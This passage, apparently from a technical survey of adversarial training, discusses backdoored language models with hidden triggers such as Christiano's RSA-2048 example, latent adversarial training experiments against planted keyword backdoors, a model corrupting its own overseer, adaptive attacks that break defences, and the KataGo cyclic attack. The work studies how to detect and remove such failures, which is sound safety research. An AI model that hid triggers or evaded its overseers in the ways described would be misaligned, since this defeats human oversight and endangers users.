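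But Anthropic succeeded partly by choosing an easier goal. Redwood counted a single injury as a catastrophe, whereas Anthropic tolerates individual harmful answers as long as no single strategy works on nearly all harmful questions. Every version of Anthropic's filter would have failed Redwood's standard. The comparison is therefore good evidence that this kind of research can lead to a useful product, but it does little to show that adversarial training can achieve the reliability Redwood wanted.

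These results are even weaker evidence about a model with bad aims of its own. Anthropic's filters are built to stop human misuse, and in every red-teaming exercise the adversary was a person seeking help from a model that was not trying to deceive anyone. Such a person has to work through the prompt, gets less capable help when disguising a request, and may lose the account. A misaligned model would write the text that the filter reads, so it could choose its own disguise, and nobody has measured how much ability it would lose by doing so. Its harmful output might also have no recognisable subject. Instructions for a nerve agent look like chemistry, but a flaw deliberately planted in a program may look like any other line of code.

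Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new constitution could extend their method to misaligned behaviour, but their experiments don't test this. Helping with weapons does meet one of Redwood's criteria for a better task, since only a capable model can do this kind of harm. But the filter's mistakes still come from failing to understand the text, as they did with Redwood's injury filter.

The operational lessons carry over more easily because they don't depend on the adversary's motives. The 128 extra tokens and the eleven months of unfiltered traffic would have been just as useful to a treacherous model as to a human attacker. A more accurate classifier would not have fixed either problem.

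## Training against failures that cannot be written down as inputs

Paul Christiano describes a model that behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, in which case it does something catastrophic. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and nobody has found its two prime factors. No adversary could therefore catch the model by trying inputs, even if the adversary understood the model perfectly.

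The model can check the factors of RSA-2048 with one multiplication, but finding them is infeasible with any known method on existing computers. If each prime has 1,024 binary digits, there are about $10^{305}$ candidates. Close guesses don't help the adversary narrow the search, because a guess with one wrong digit produces the same good behaviour as an unrelated input. The adversary therefore finds no failures to train against, and the model passes every test. It may then behave well in deployment for years, until somebody publishes the factors and they appear in its input.

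A long clean record is no comfort here, because the only input that matters can't occur in the test.

### Conditions that are easier to check than to create

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* generalises the example to a condition $\alpha(x)$ on the input $x$. A search over concrete inputs becomes difficult whenever it is easier to check whether $\alpha(x)$ holds than to produce an $x$ for which it does.

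In a more ordinary case, a model trained on web text from many years could behave badly only when the year is 2030. Testers can type "2030" into a prompt, but the model might misbehave only when it sees a large body of consistent news from that year, which nobody can write in advance.

Some conditions are even harder to train against, because nobody knows whether any input meets them. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 has factors, so an adversary could prove that a triggering input exists. If the trigger is instead a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers, the adversary can't prove that such an input exists.

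Christiano's worry applies even without cryptography. He considers a case where finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching would turn up 24 failures. More searching would always help, but a deployment that gave the model a thousand times as much varied experience would turn up ten more, which the developer would see for the first time in use.

### What counts as acceptable

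An adversary that looks for failures of this kind needs a standard that a model could meet on every input. Christiano calls this standard acceptability and sets two conditions for it, which Hubinger's essay describes. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, its developers can be happy with it. Second, requiring the model always to behave acceptably must not make a hard training problem much harder.

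The first condition keeps the standard from being too weak, because a developer could not be happy with a model that met a standard allowing sabotage. The second keeps it from being too strong, because no model could avoid every wrong answer. An honest mistake is therefore acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. For example, it is acceptable for a medical model to miss a rare disease but not to hide a diagnosis from the doctor. The essay's candidates for the standard include never deceiving anyone and accepting correction from the people in charge.

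A developer could simply add a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training loss, but the RSA-2048 model would never incur it.

### Describing the situation instead of producing it

Relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a class of situations in which the model would behave unacceptably, instead of producing a specific input. The essay calls such a description a pseudo-input. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" even though nobody can produce such an input.

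Christiano wanted the permitted descriptions to meet two conditions. It should still be easy enough for a model never to behave unacceptably on any of them, and if the model does behave unacceptably on some, it should be easy for the adversary to produce one of those descriptions.

These conditions are in tension. A wider choice of descriptions helps the adversary, but some descriptions are unfair to the model. For example, "a distribution over inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal, so even a very good model would fail on it. In Christiano's version, someone has to rule out such descriptions in advance.

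Hubinger replaced that rule with a probability. If $x$ stands for what the model meets in deployment, the penalty for a model $M$ is roughly

$$\max_{\alpha}\; P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\; P\big(M \text{ behaves unacceptably on } x \mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

The adversary looks for the description $\alpha$ that maximizes the probability of the described situation multiplied by the probability that the model would fail in it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear during deployment, and a 95% chance that the model would then do something terrible. The penalty is 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%, although nobody has seen the model misbehave. The unfair description now produces only a small penalty for a good model, because failure is certain in the situation it describes but the model has almost no chance of ever being in that situation.

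The product is the probability that the situation arises and the model fails in it, so it can't exceed the model's total risk. It equals the total only if the description covers every failure. If a model has two separate triggers, each carrying a 1% risk, and the adversary describes only one, the penalty is 1% instead of about 2%, and the adversary has to find the second trigger after training has removed the first. The adversary could cover every failure by describing "any input at all", but then whoever estimates the second probability has to find the failure without the adversary's help.

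Both estimates come from an overseer, which in this proposal is built by amplification from copies of the model. Since probabilities are awkward to define for mathematical facts, the essay suggests instead asking the overseer what it would pay for a contract that pays $1 if the situation arises and the model fails in it, and that refunds the full price if the situation never arises.

### Why the overseer has to see inside

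The overseer can't estimate the second probability by experiment, because nobody can put the model in the situation, so it has to work out from the network what the model would do. With the RSA-2048 model, an overseer that could read the network would find that it multiplies two numbers, compares the product with a fixed 617-digit number, and runs a harmful plan if they match. The overseer could then predict the failure without knowing the factors.

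The overseer only needs to consider conditions that the model can test, because other conditions can't affect the model's behaviour. An overseer built from copies of the model should have all of the model's knowledge about these conditions.

The overseer can also penalize a model without proof that it is bad. It starts out uncertain and should stay uncertain about anything it can't read, so an opaque network gets a high penalty by default. To flag a bad model, the adversary needs only a plausible failure that the readable parts of the network don't rule out.

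Confirming that a good model is acceptable is much harder. Developers have to find a network that is acceptable, performs about as well as its competitors, and is readable enough for the overseer to be confident in it. Hubinger thought this condition seemed the most critical. He expected developers to need some combination of inspecting finished networks, rewarding readability during training, and choosing designs that are easier to read. He wrote that the approach seems to have little chance of working if no method makes networks readable enough.

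Even good tools might miss some cases. A network could spread its check for a trigger across a complicated set of arithmetic operations, and no known method can efficiently tell in general whether two circuits compute the same thing. A model might also have no trigger yet. Hubinger describes a model that behaves well now but would become deceptive if it had longer to think or learned more about its situation. The overseer would then have to predict what the model would conclude, because the network contains no trigger condition to find.

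### An overseer that is not compromised

Because the overseer consists of copies of the model under suspicion, a model with bad aims might corrupt its own inspection. The proposed remedy is to build the overseer from an older version that the developers already trust. Suppose a model needs at least $r$ further training steps before it could fool that overseer. Before step $r$, the overseer runs a binary search over the versions made since the trusted one to find where unacceptable behaviour began, and training restarts from just before that point. Searching 1,000 versions takes about ten checks, provided that the behaviour persists in later versions once it appears. The scheme only has to keep training from reaching a bad model, so it doesn't need to repair every possible one.

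Penalising a model based on the overseer's verdicts might teach it to look acceptable and so make bad behaviour harder to detect. One reader of the essay raised this objection, and Hubinger agreed that it was one of the main concerns. He answered that the penalty only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he thought, the developer faces ordinary overfitting, which seemed solvable to him, rather than a model actively trying to trick anyone.

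Christiano was more cautious about this in 2018, warning that repeated training might remove exactly the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought that if developers had any doubts about their methods and then saw one potential catastrophe inside a model, they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project instead of training the problem away.

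Hubinger's essay also suggests two ways to make the overseer's job easier. Developers could use a model only on inputs to which the model itself would assign a high probability of appearing in training, which would exclude the factors of RSA-2048. Or they could train several models and act only when all of them agree, so that a single good model could block a bad action. This works only if the models differ enough not to share the same flaw.

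A third suggestion is to use a theorem prover with no other abilities as the adversary. It would prove statements of the form "if this assumption is true, some input makes the model misbehave", and training would reward it for using the most probable assumptions. It could show that the model would misbehave if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists, without settling the hypothesis. Its narrow task might also leave it too little information about the world to learn deception.

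### Perturbing the model's internal state

Researchers have tested a much simpler relative of this proposal, called latent adversarial training. A network turns its input into lists of numbers called activations, which each layer alters and passes on to the next. The adversary changes these numbers directly, as it does when perturbing embeddings, but deeper in the network. Unlike the proposal, this method uses no descriptions, estimated probabilities or overseer.

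Split the network into an early part $f_{\theta_1}$, which turns an input into activations, and a later part $g_{\theta_2}$, which turns activations into an output. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is the usual min-max formula, with the perturbation $\delta_i$ applied to the activations instead of the input. As before, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation, and gradient steps approximately solve both the maximization and the minimization.

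A toy version of the RSA-2048 model shows why this might work. Suppose one activation, $h$, is 0 for ordinary inputs and 1 when the factors are present, and the model misbehaves whenever $h$ is above 0.5. Nobody can write an input that raises $h$, but an adversary allowed to increase $h$ directly by up to 0.6 can trigger the misbehaviour. Training can then weaken the connection between $h$ and the misbehaviour, even if nobody knows what $h$ detects.

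Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) made the general version of this argument in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. Later layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than raw inputs do, so a failure that is hard to trigger from the input may be easier to trigger from those layers. The researchers wanted to protect against failures that the developer hasn't thought of, rather than against an attacker who can manipulate the network's internals.

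### Planted triggers in classifiers

To test the idea, Casper and colleagues planted backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. They then trained the models further on clean data that contained no triggers and measured how much of each backdoor remained. They compared three kinds of further training: one with adversarial changes to the activations, one with adversarial changes to the input (or to the embeddings, for text), and one with random changes to the activations.

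The image model was a ResNet-50, a standard photo classifier, with eight backdoors. Four responded to a small patch pasted onto the photograph, and four to a natural feature that some photographs already contained. The text model was a classifier trained on Redwood's injury data. Its eight backdoors were mislabelled snippets that each appeared 250 times in the training data, so the model had memorised the wrong answers.

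Stronger adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat, so the researchers ran each method at many strengths and compared the best trade-offs. The table shows how much more the area under the trade-off curve improved with latent training than with input or embedding training.

| Model | Test | Advantage of latent training |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 18 kinds of attack not used in training | 68% |
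| Photographs | Patch triggers | 68% |
| Photographs | Natural-feature triggers | 1.5% |
| Injury text | Attacks that people had written for Redwood | 1.1% |
| Injury text | Memorised snippets | 1.0% |

Only the first two advantages are large. The advantage nearly vanished for the natural features, which resemble the triggers Hubinger worried about more than a pasted patch does, since a date or a sign of deployment is also an ordinary part of the input.

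In the same experiments, ordinary adversarial training left most versions of the photo classifier *more* vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks than the model had been before. With some settings, both ordinary and latent adversarial training also made a language model more susceptible to its planted backdoor.

The second warning matters a lot because the method has many settings. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by trying several and keeping one that did well on both ordinary accuracy and robustness. They could measure robustness because they had planted the failures themselves. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a setting has weakened or strengthened the backdoor.

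### Planted triggers in chat models

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific goal. In the first version, the adversary pushes the model away from the right answer in whatever direction raises the loss. In their targeted version, it pushes the model towards a particular bad answer $\tilde y$:

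$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

The developer then trains the model to give the good answer $y$ while the perturbation is in place. This requires examples of the bad behaviour, but not of the trigger. The researchers perturbed four layers at once. They perturbed only the prompt positions, so that the adversary couldn't write the bad answer directly.

They applied this to five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors through RLHF. Each model normally refused harmful requests but complied when the prompt contained a certain keyword. The baseline was direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Both methods trained on the same general collection of harmful and harmless answers, not answers that the backdoors had produced.

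A reward model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. The table gives average scores with the trigger present for the four models that have published figures at every stage.

| Trigger | Before training | Preference training | With latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
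| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Preference training alone left most of the backdoors working, and in the fifth model it made the backdoor slightly stronger. Adding latent perturbations helped greatly in every case. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were less than one percentage point lower than with preference training alone, and each run took under 12 hours on a single GPU.

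But the training did not completely remove the backdoors. After the same training, the last three models in the table scored between 3.9 and 4.0 without the trigger, so the apple-juice keyword still lowered the score by almost four points and the other two keywords by more than one. An average score also can't show whether every answer got slightly worse or a few remained very harmful.

The researchers then also used approximate triggers in training, which a red team had reconstructed. Scores with the real trigger rose further in all four models, though the apple-juice model reached only 0.7. Partial knowledge of a trigger and latent perturbations seem to work well together, which is useful to a developer whose testers have found something suspicious but can't identify the exact trigger.

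Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest a solution to the problem raised by the Sleeper Agents study, which found that adversarial training could even strengthen a planted date trigger. Five keyword backdoors in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters are too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the developer knew roughly what the bad behaviour would look like.

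### Removed or only suppressed

A backdoor that no longer responds to its keyword might still be in the network. The same paper has indirect evidence from another task, in which the researchers tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. They then retrained the model up to 20 times on two examples of the forgotten material. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance when the training to forget had not used latent perturbations, compared with 59.9% when it had.

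The knowledge was harder to recover, but two examples were enough to recover most of it. The researchers say their results support, but don't confirm, the hypothesis that latent training removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour. The recovery figures seem to be evidence against this hypothesis, at least for knowledge, which may be more deeply embedded than a response to a keyword.

Latent adversarial training at first looked very good against jailbreaks. The researchers combined it with refusal training and embedding perturbations on Llama-3-8B. Attacks that start the model's answer with compliant words then succeeded 6.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% after refusal training alone, though the model's MMLU score fell by 2.6 points. On an older Llama model, the combination matched or beat a leading method based on discrete search on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes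 through the network. But the researchers could still get round the defence by asking about the history of a weapon. In Hu and colleagues' later tests, latent adversarial training did no better than perturbing embeddings, so perturbing activations around a narrow set of prompts evidently isn't enough to protect against very different prompts.

### Later work on unknown triggers

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how latent training changes a network's internal representation of refusal, which has more to do with jailbreaks than with hidden triggers.

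Other researchers try to remove unknown backdoors using known ones. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested one such method, Locphylax, against triggers of a word, a sentence or a paragraph. After treatment, the triggers worked on average 5.9% of the time in Mistral-7B, 4.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Llama-3-8B, and the models kept about 95% accuracy on clean inputs. These rates are low for a commercial product under attack, but they would be far too high for a trigger for catastrophic behavior, since an attacker could try it more than once.

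*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies whether training a model to ignore some triggers also makes it ignore others. The researchers planted eight kinds of backdoor in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models by continuing their pretraining. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into ordinary web text and left the text after it unchanged, which taught the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there. They also trained control models on the same sort of text without triggers. A backdoor can fade through further training alone, so any claim to have removed an unknown trigger needs this control.

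A defender who knows the trigger has a much easier problem. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes this knowledge, so its defender can add the trigger to any prompt. The aim is for the model to answer triggered prompts as it would without the trigger. This is sensible once an investigation has found a backdoor, but a defender couldn't use it on the RSA-2048 model because they can't produce a triggered prompt.

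Methods that use known backdoors to counter an unknown one depend on the model storing both in a similar way. This is plausible when both are triggered by keywords and were planted by fine-tuning, but it is a much bigger assumption when the known backdoor is triggered by a keyword and the unknown one by the model's own judgement that nobody is watching.

### How far practice is from the proposal

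A layer's activations can take values that no real input produces. Casper and colleagues consider this a strength of the method because it lets the adversary reach a bad state without finding an input that leads there. But training may also target states the model could never be in. Hubinger's penalty would ignore those states because it multiplies by the chance that the situation arises, whereas latent training treats every perturbation within the limit as equally important.

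This can penalise a good model. For example, a model needs some internal representation of fraud to predict what a fraudster will do next, and a perturbation might turn that prediction into the model's own behaviour. Training against that perturbation could damage a useful ability without making the model safer. Casper and colleagues reduced the problem by clipping perturbed activations to the range that occurred in the current batch of ordinary inputs. However, if a trigger works by driving an activation beyond that range, the adversary cannot reproduce its effect.

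The limit on the perturbation's size causes a similar difficulty. In the toy model, an adversary that could add only 0.3 to $h$ would never reach the threshold of 0.5, so training would not fix the failure. Even with a limit of 0.6, training could lower the loss by moving the threshold to 0.9. The perturbation would stop working, but the real factors would still set $h$ to 1 and cause the catastrophe. Raising the limit fixes this but risks disrupting everything else the network does.

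The targeted version also needs examples of the bad behaviour. Developers can realistically supply these for weapon instructions, which look much the same whatever triggers them. This is harder for a model that developed its own aims in training, because developers may not know what it would do with an opportunity. They could invent examples of sabotage or deception, but success would then depend on how closely those resemble the model's own plans. A planted keyword is also a fairly simple target for the adversary, because one fixed signal triggers one fixed response. A deceptive model might instead reach a decision by reasoning from many small clues over a long answer, and there may be no single shift in the activations at the prompt that reproduces this process.

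Relaxed adversarial training would give developers an estimate of the remaining risk, but they would need to interpret networks far more thoroughly than the experiments described here require. Latent adversarial training doesn't require this and runs on one GPU, but it provides no estimate of the remaining risk, so Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether their training had worked by typing in the keyword.

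## What it shows when a model withstands the attacks tried

One failure proves that a model has a flaw. A search that finds no failure shows only that this adversary, with this budget, didn't find one. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 90% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that the search would find such a flaw with probability $d$. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw becomes

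$$\frac{0.9\,(1-d)}{0.9\,(1-d)+0.1}$$

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of having a flaw, and let $d$ be the chance that a tester would find the flaw if it exists. If a tester with $d=0.95$ finds no failures, the probability of a flaw falls to 31%. With $d=0.05$ it stays at about 90%, so the result is almost worthless as evidence. Both testers would report finding no failures. Testers can roughly estimate $d$ by planting flaws, but only for flaws like the planted ones, and statistical estimates of risk cover only inputs like those sampled.

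### Failures the testers never reach

Christiano's example of a model whose $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find gives a reason to expect $d$ to be low. If deployment gives the model $k$ times as much varied experience as the search did, about $\log_2 k$ more failures will appear, however long the search was. If the amount of deployment is fixed, each doubling of the search leaves one fewer failure to appear in deployment, so reducing that number from ten to five takes 32 times as much searching. Christiano thought some gap of this kind was inevitable, because the world is many times more complex than any training procedure.

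The doubling is illustrative rather than measured. A model might have only a few serious flaws, in which case a good search could find them all. Christiano also hoped that relaxed adversarial training would make the adversary's job easier.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find every failure, but objected that it would be very hard to give a strong argument that it had. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model needs that argument, because without it the developer can't tell a complete list of failures from one with a gap.

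### Defences that passed their own tests

Defences for image classifiers have a long record of passing their creators' tests and later being broken. Athalye and colleagues in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, re-examined published defences and broke many of them with adaptive attacks.

An honest test can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a standard gradient attack makes no progress. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by calculating the gradient as if that step were missing. A developer who ran only the standard attack would mistake a hidden gradient for robustness.

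In 2023, FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* divided defences into those that somebody had broken and those that nobody had yet made a concerted effort to break. This was a little unfair to the field, since attacks on images had become harder and some defences still partly worked. One of the best defences of the time, which had no proof of robustness, correctly classified 74% of ordinary photographs and 43% of attacked ones.

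The pattern has continued with language models. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences, generally more than 90% of the time, although the defences' original tests had shown failure rates near zero.

### Superhuman Go programs

Researchers have tried to stop the attack on KataGo that FAR AI cited in its case about vulnerable helpers. Go should favour the defender, since an attacker can make only legal moves.

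In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained their attacker by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but couldn't see its weights. The attacker first played weak early versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones, which then got more and more time to search.

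The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

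A tester who had stopped there would have reported a successful defence, but the researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found an unrelated weakness. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games against the patched program when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is well beyond human strength. Against the original program at ten million positions per move, it won 72% of games, but only 50 were played, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

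The attacker played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. The trick was also not hard to carry out once somebody had found it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it as a playing partner, yet as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness.

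### Three defences and what they fixed

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

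The table shows how new or retrained attackers did against each program. The last column gives the total computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the program.

| Program | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
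| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
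| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the original attacker's share at 14%. The 10% is the later estimate.)

Adversarial training did protect KataGo against the attacks it trained on. The original cyclic attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version, even when KataGo examined just 32 positions per move. In the nine-round series, each new version quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time with a moderate amount of search, and it kept beating the earlier ones. A developer who tested only against old attacks would have seen steady progress to nearly perfect scores.

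It also made some new attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, the new cyclic attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, and training it further stopped helping. Wang and colleagues also needed more computation for each gain in win rate once KataGo had trained on cyclic positions, and thought that much more of this training might make exploiting the program take too much computation to be practical.

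But KataGo did not learn a general defense from the training. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside it. An amateur can answer all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring in time, while KataGo had to learn each variation separately. The gift attack was a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rules against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing.

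The vision transformer, which had learned only from its own games, shared the weakness. The original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 positions per move. This result rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause. Learning from self-play remains a likely cause, since a program that plays only itself has little reason to explore odd positions. The high figure in the last column mostly reflects the compute used to train the original attacker, since the transformer was a small project. Retraining the attacker took about 409 processor-days, and training the transformer took 563.

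Defending the program also made it weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the version that came out of the nine rounds lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo of 2022.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against a fixed attack takes little computation, and that most of the computation goes into finding the next attack. In their series, training the attacker took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program robust, and that the obvious way to build such a collection is to find attacks faster. Their results cover programs up to May 2024 and do not prove that a robust one is impossible. But they show that after nine rounds of attack and repair, a program can win almost every game against each earlier attacker and still lose to the next one.

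### Whether larger models are harder to break

If scale alone made models robust, developers could wait for larger models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, mainly on classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary errors didn't count against its robustness.

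Without adversarial training, the effect of model size depended on the task. On film reviews, gradient search fooled the smallest model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collects similarly mixed findings from earlier work on chat models. RLHF-trained models became harder to red team as they grew, but larger models needed fewer examples of bad behaviour in the prompt before they copied it.

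Adversarial training made models of every size tested more robust. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of these and ordinary examples. On several tasks, attack success fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round required more.

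Larger models were also more robust to a modest change in the attack. In training, the adversary always added its text at the end of the prompt. When the researchers moved it to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably kept its robustness. Testing only with the text at the end would not have revealed these losses.

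To compare the two sides, the researchers calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. If $A$ is the attacker's computation and $D$ the defender's, the relationship is roughly

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

When $s=1$, the attacker must double their computation to match a doubling of the defender's. Howe and colleagues found $s$ below 1 for every model they studied. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 41%. So for a model of fixed size, the attacker gains an advantage as both sides add computation. But larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of defence, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than attack if this trend continued. That is a long extrapolation from spam filters, and other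 attacks may scale differently, as the stock disguises did in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests.

Canale reanalysed the spam data from Howe and colleagues to ask how the defender's own bill grows. To bring attack success to 10% or less, the computation needed for adversarial training grew with the number of parameters $N$ as

$$N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much defensive computation. Pretraining on the same text costs about ten times as much, so the defence takes a falling share of the total. This is encouraging as far as it goes. But the data came from models with no more than 2.6 billion parameters, the number of training rounds changed with size, and the attack had the same strength at every size and was of the same kind as the one used in training. Canale's figure is the cost of withstanding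 a known attacker who doesn't improve. It is also a single-author preprint.

In a separate pilot, Canale planted a backdoor in chat models of five sizes. Knowing the trigger mattered far more than model size for removing the backdoor. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor, but safety training without that knowledge left it in place at four of the five sizes.

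### Proving that no failure exists

Verification tries to replace the search with a proof. If $S(x,y)$ means that output $y$ is acceptable for input $x$, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs allowed, a verifier tries to establish that

$$S\big(x,f(x)\big)\ \text{ holds for every } x\in\mathcal{X}$$

for a model $f$. A successful proof would settle what no number of failed attacks can. It would cover every adversary limited to $\mathcal{X}$, including ones nobody has thought of.

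The linear classifier from the start of this subject shows how a proof can cover every change an adversary could make without checking each one. It had 1,000 inputs, weights of ±0.1 and a score of +3. If the adversary can change each input by at most 0.02, the score can fall by at most 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2. The score therefore stays at +1 or above, and the class can't flip.

Christiano describes verification as the dual, in the optimisation-theory sense, of the adversary's search. The adversary looks for one bad input. The matching proof of safety lists a check for every input, so it is exponentially long. A verifier can shorten the proof by assuming a stronger adversary than the real one. If the stronger adversary can't cause a failure, the real one can't either.

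A simple example is a network with two internal units, $h_1=x$ and $h_2=1-x$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and the output is $h_1+h_2$. The output is always 1. A simple verifier tracks only that each unit lies between 0 and 1, which in effect lets the adversary set the two separately. The adversary can then set both to 1 and get an output of 2, though no real input does this. If the safety limit is 1.9, the proof fails even though the network is safe, while a limit of 2.1 allows a very short proof. In large networks, this overestimate can grow over many layers, which is one reason useful proofs are hard to get.

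Guarantees for photograph classifiers have been limited. The leading 2022 defence of this kind guaranteed 54.6% accuracy against changes too small to see, and reached 77.8% when the changes were a third as large. The best classifier without such guarantees correctly classified 91.0% of unaltered photographs. The guarantee also covers only the set $\mathcal{X}$, so a proof about small pixel changes does not cover a rotated image.

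Writing the specification $S$ is an even bigger obstacle. The rule that a tiny change to a photograph must not alter its label is easy to write down, but nobody can write a formula for "does nothing catastrophic". Christiano thought this problem looked unfixable at first, but suggested three partial answers. Developers could train a slow, reliable model of the overseer and use it as the specification for a fast one, since the slow model would not have to run in deployment. They could start from a weaker overseer that they already trust and carry the guarantee forward each time they amplify it. Or they could do without a specification and extend the overseer's judgement to the wider set of moves that the strengthened adversary may make, which is the idea behind relaxed adversarial training. This last approach would give a statistical argument rather than a traditional proof.

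Shah thought the lack of a specification was enough by itself to rule out verification. He also expected the second-best version, in which a proof transfers a guarantee from one model to another, to need orders of magnitude more queries than training, and he expected the ratio to get worse in complex environments. Christiano replied that this needn't hold if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. If a slight adjustment to almost any model would give it the property, training for it might take little extra compute. No experiment has settled this for anything like a modern chatbot.

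### After the next update

Even a perfect test describes only the model as it was when tested, and developers keep updating models and fine-tuning them for new uses. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that testing a model's inputs and outputs can't guarantee how it will behave after the next update. Under mild conditions, for any set of forbidden responses and any set of training data, there is a network that never gives a forbidden response now but does so after one training step on that data. No amount of questioning before that step can distinguish it from a network that would stay safe.

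The proof depends on the fact that different parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour. Take a model that multiplies its input by two numbers, $f(x)=w_2w_1x$. One version has $w_1=w_2=1$, and another has $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$. Both return $x$ for every input, so no question can separate them. Now train each for one step on the example $x=1$ with a target of 0, using squared error (with the usual factor of one half) and a step size of 0.1. Each weight moves in proportion to the other:

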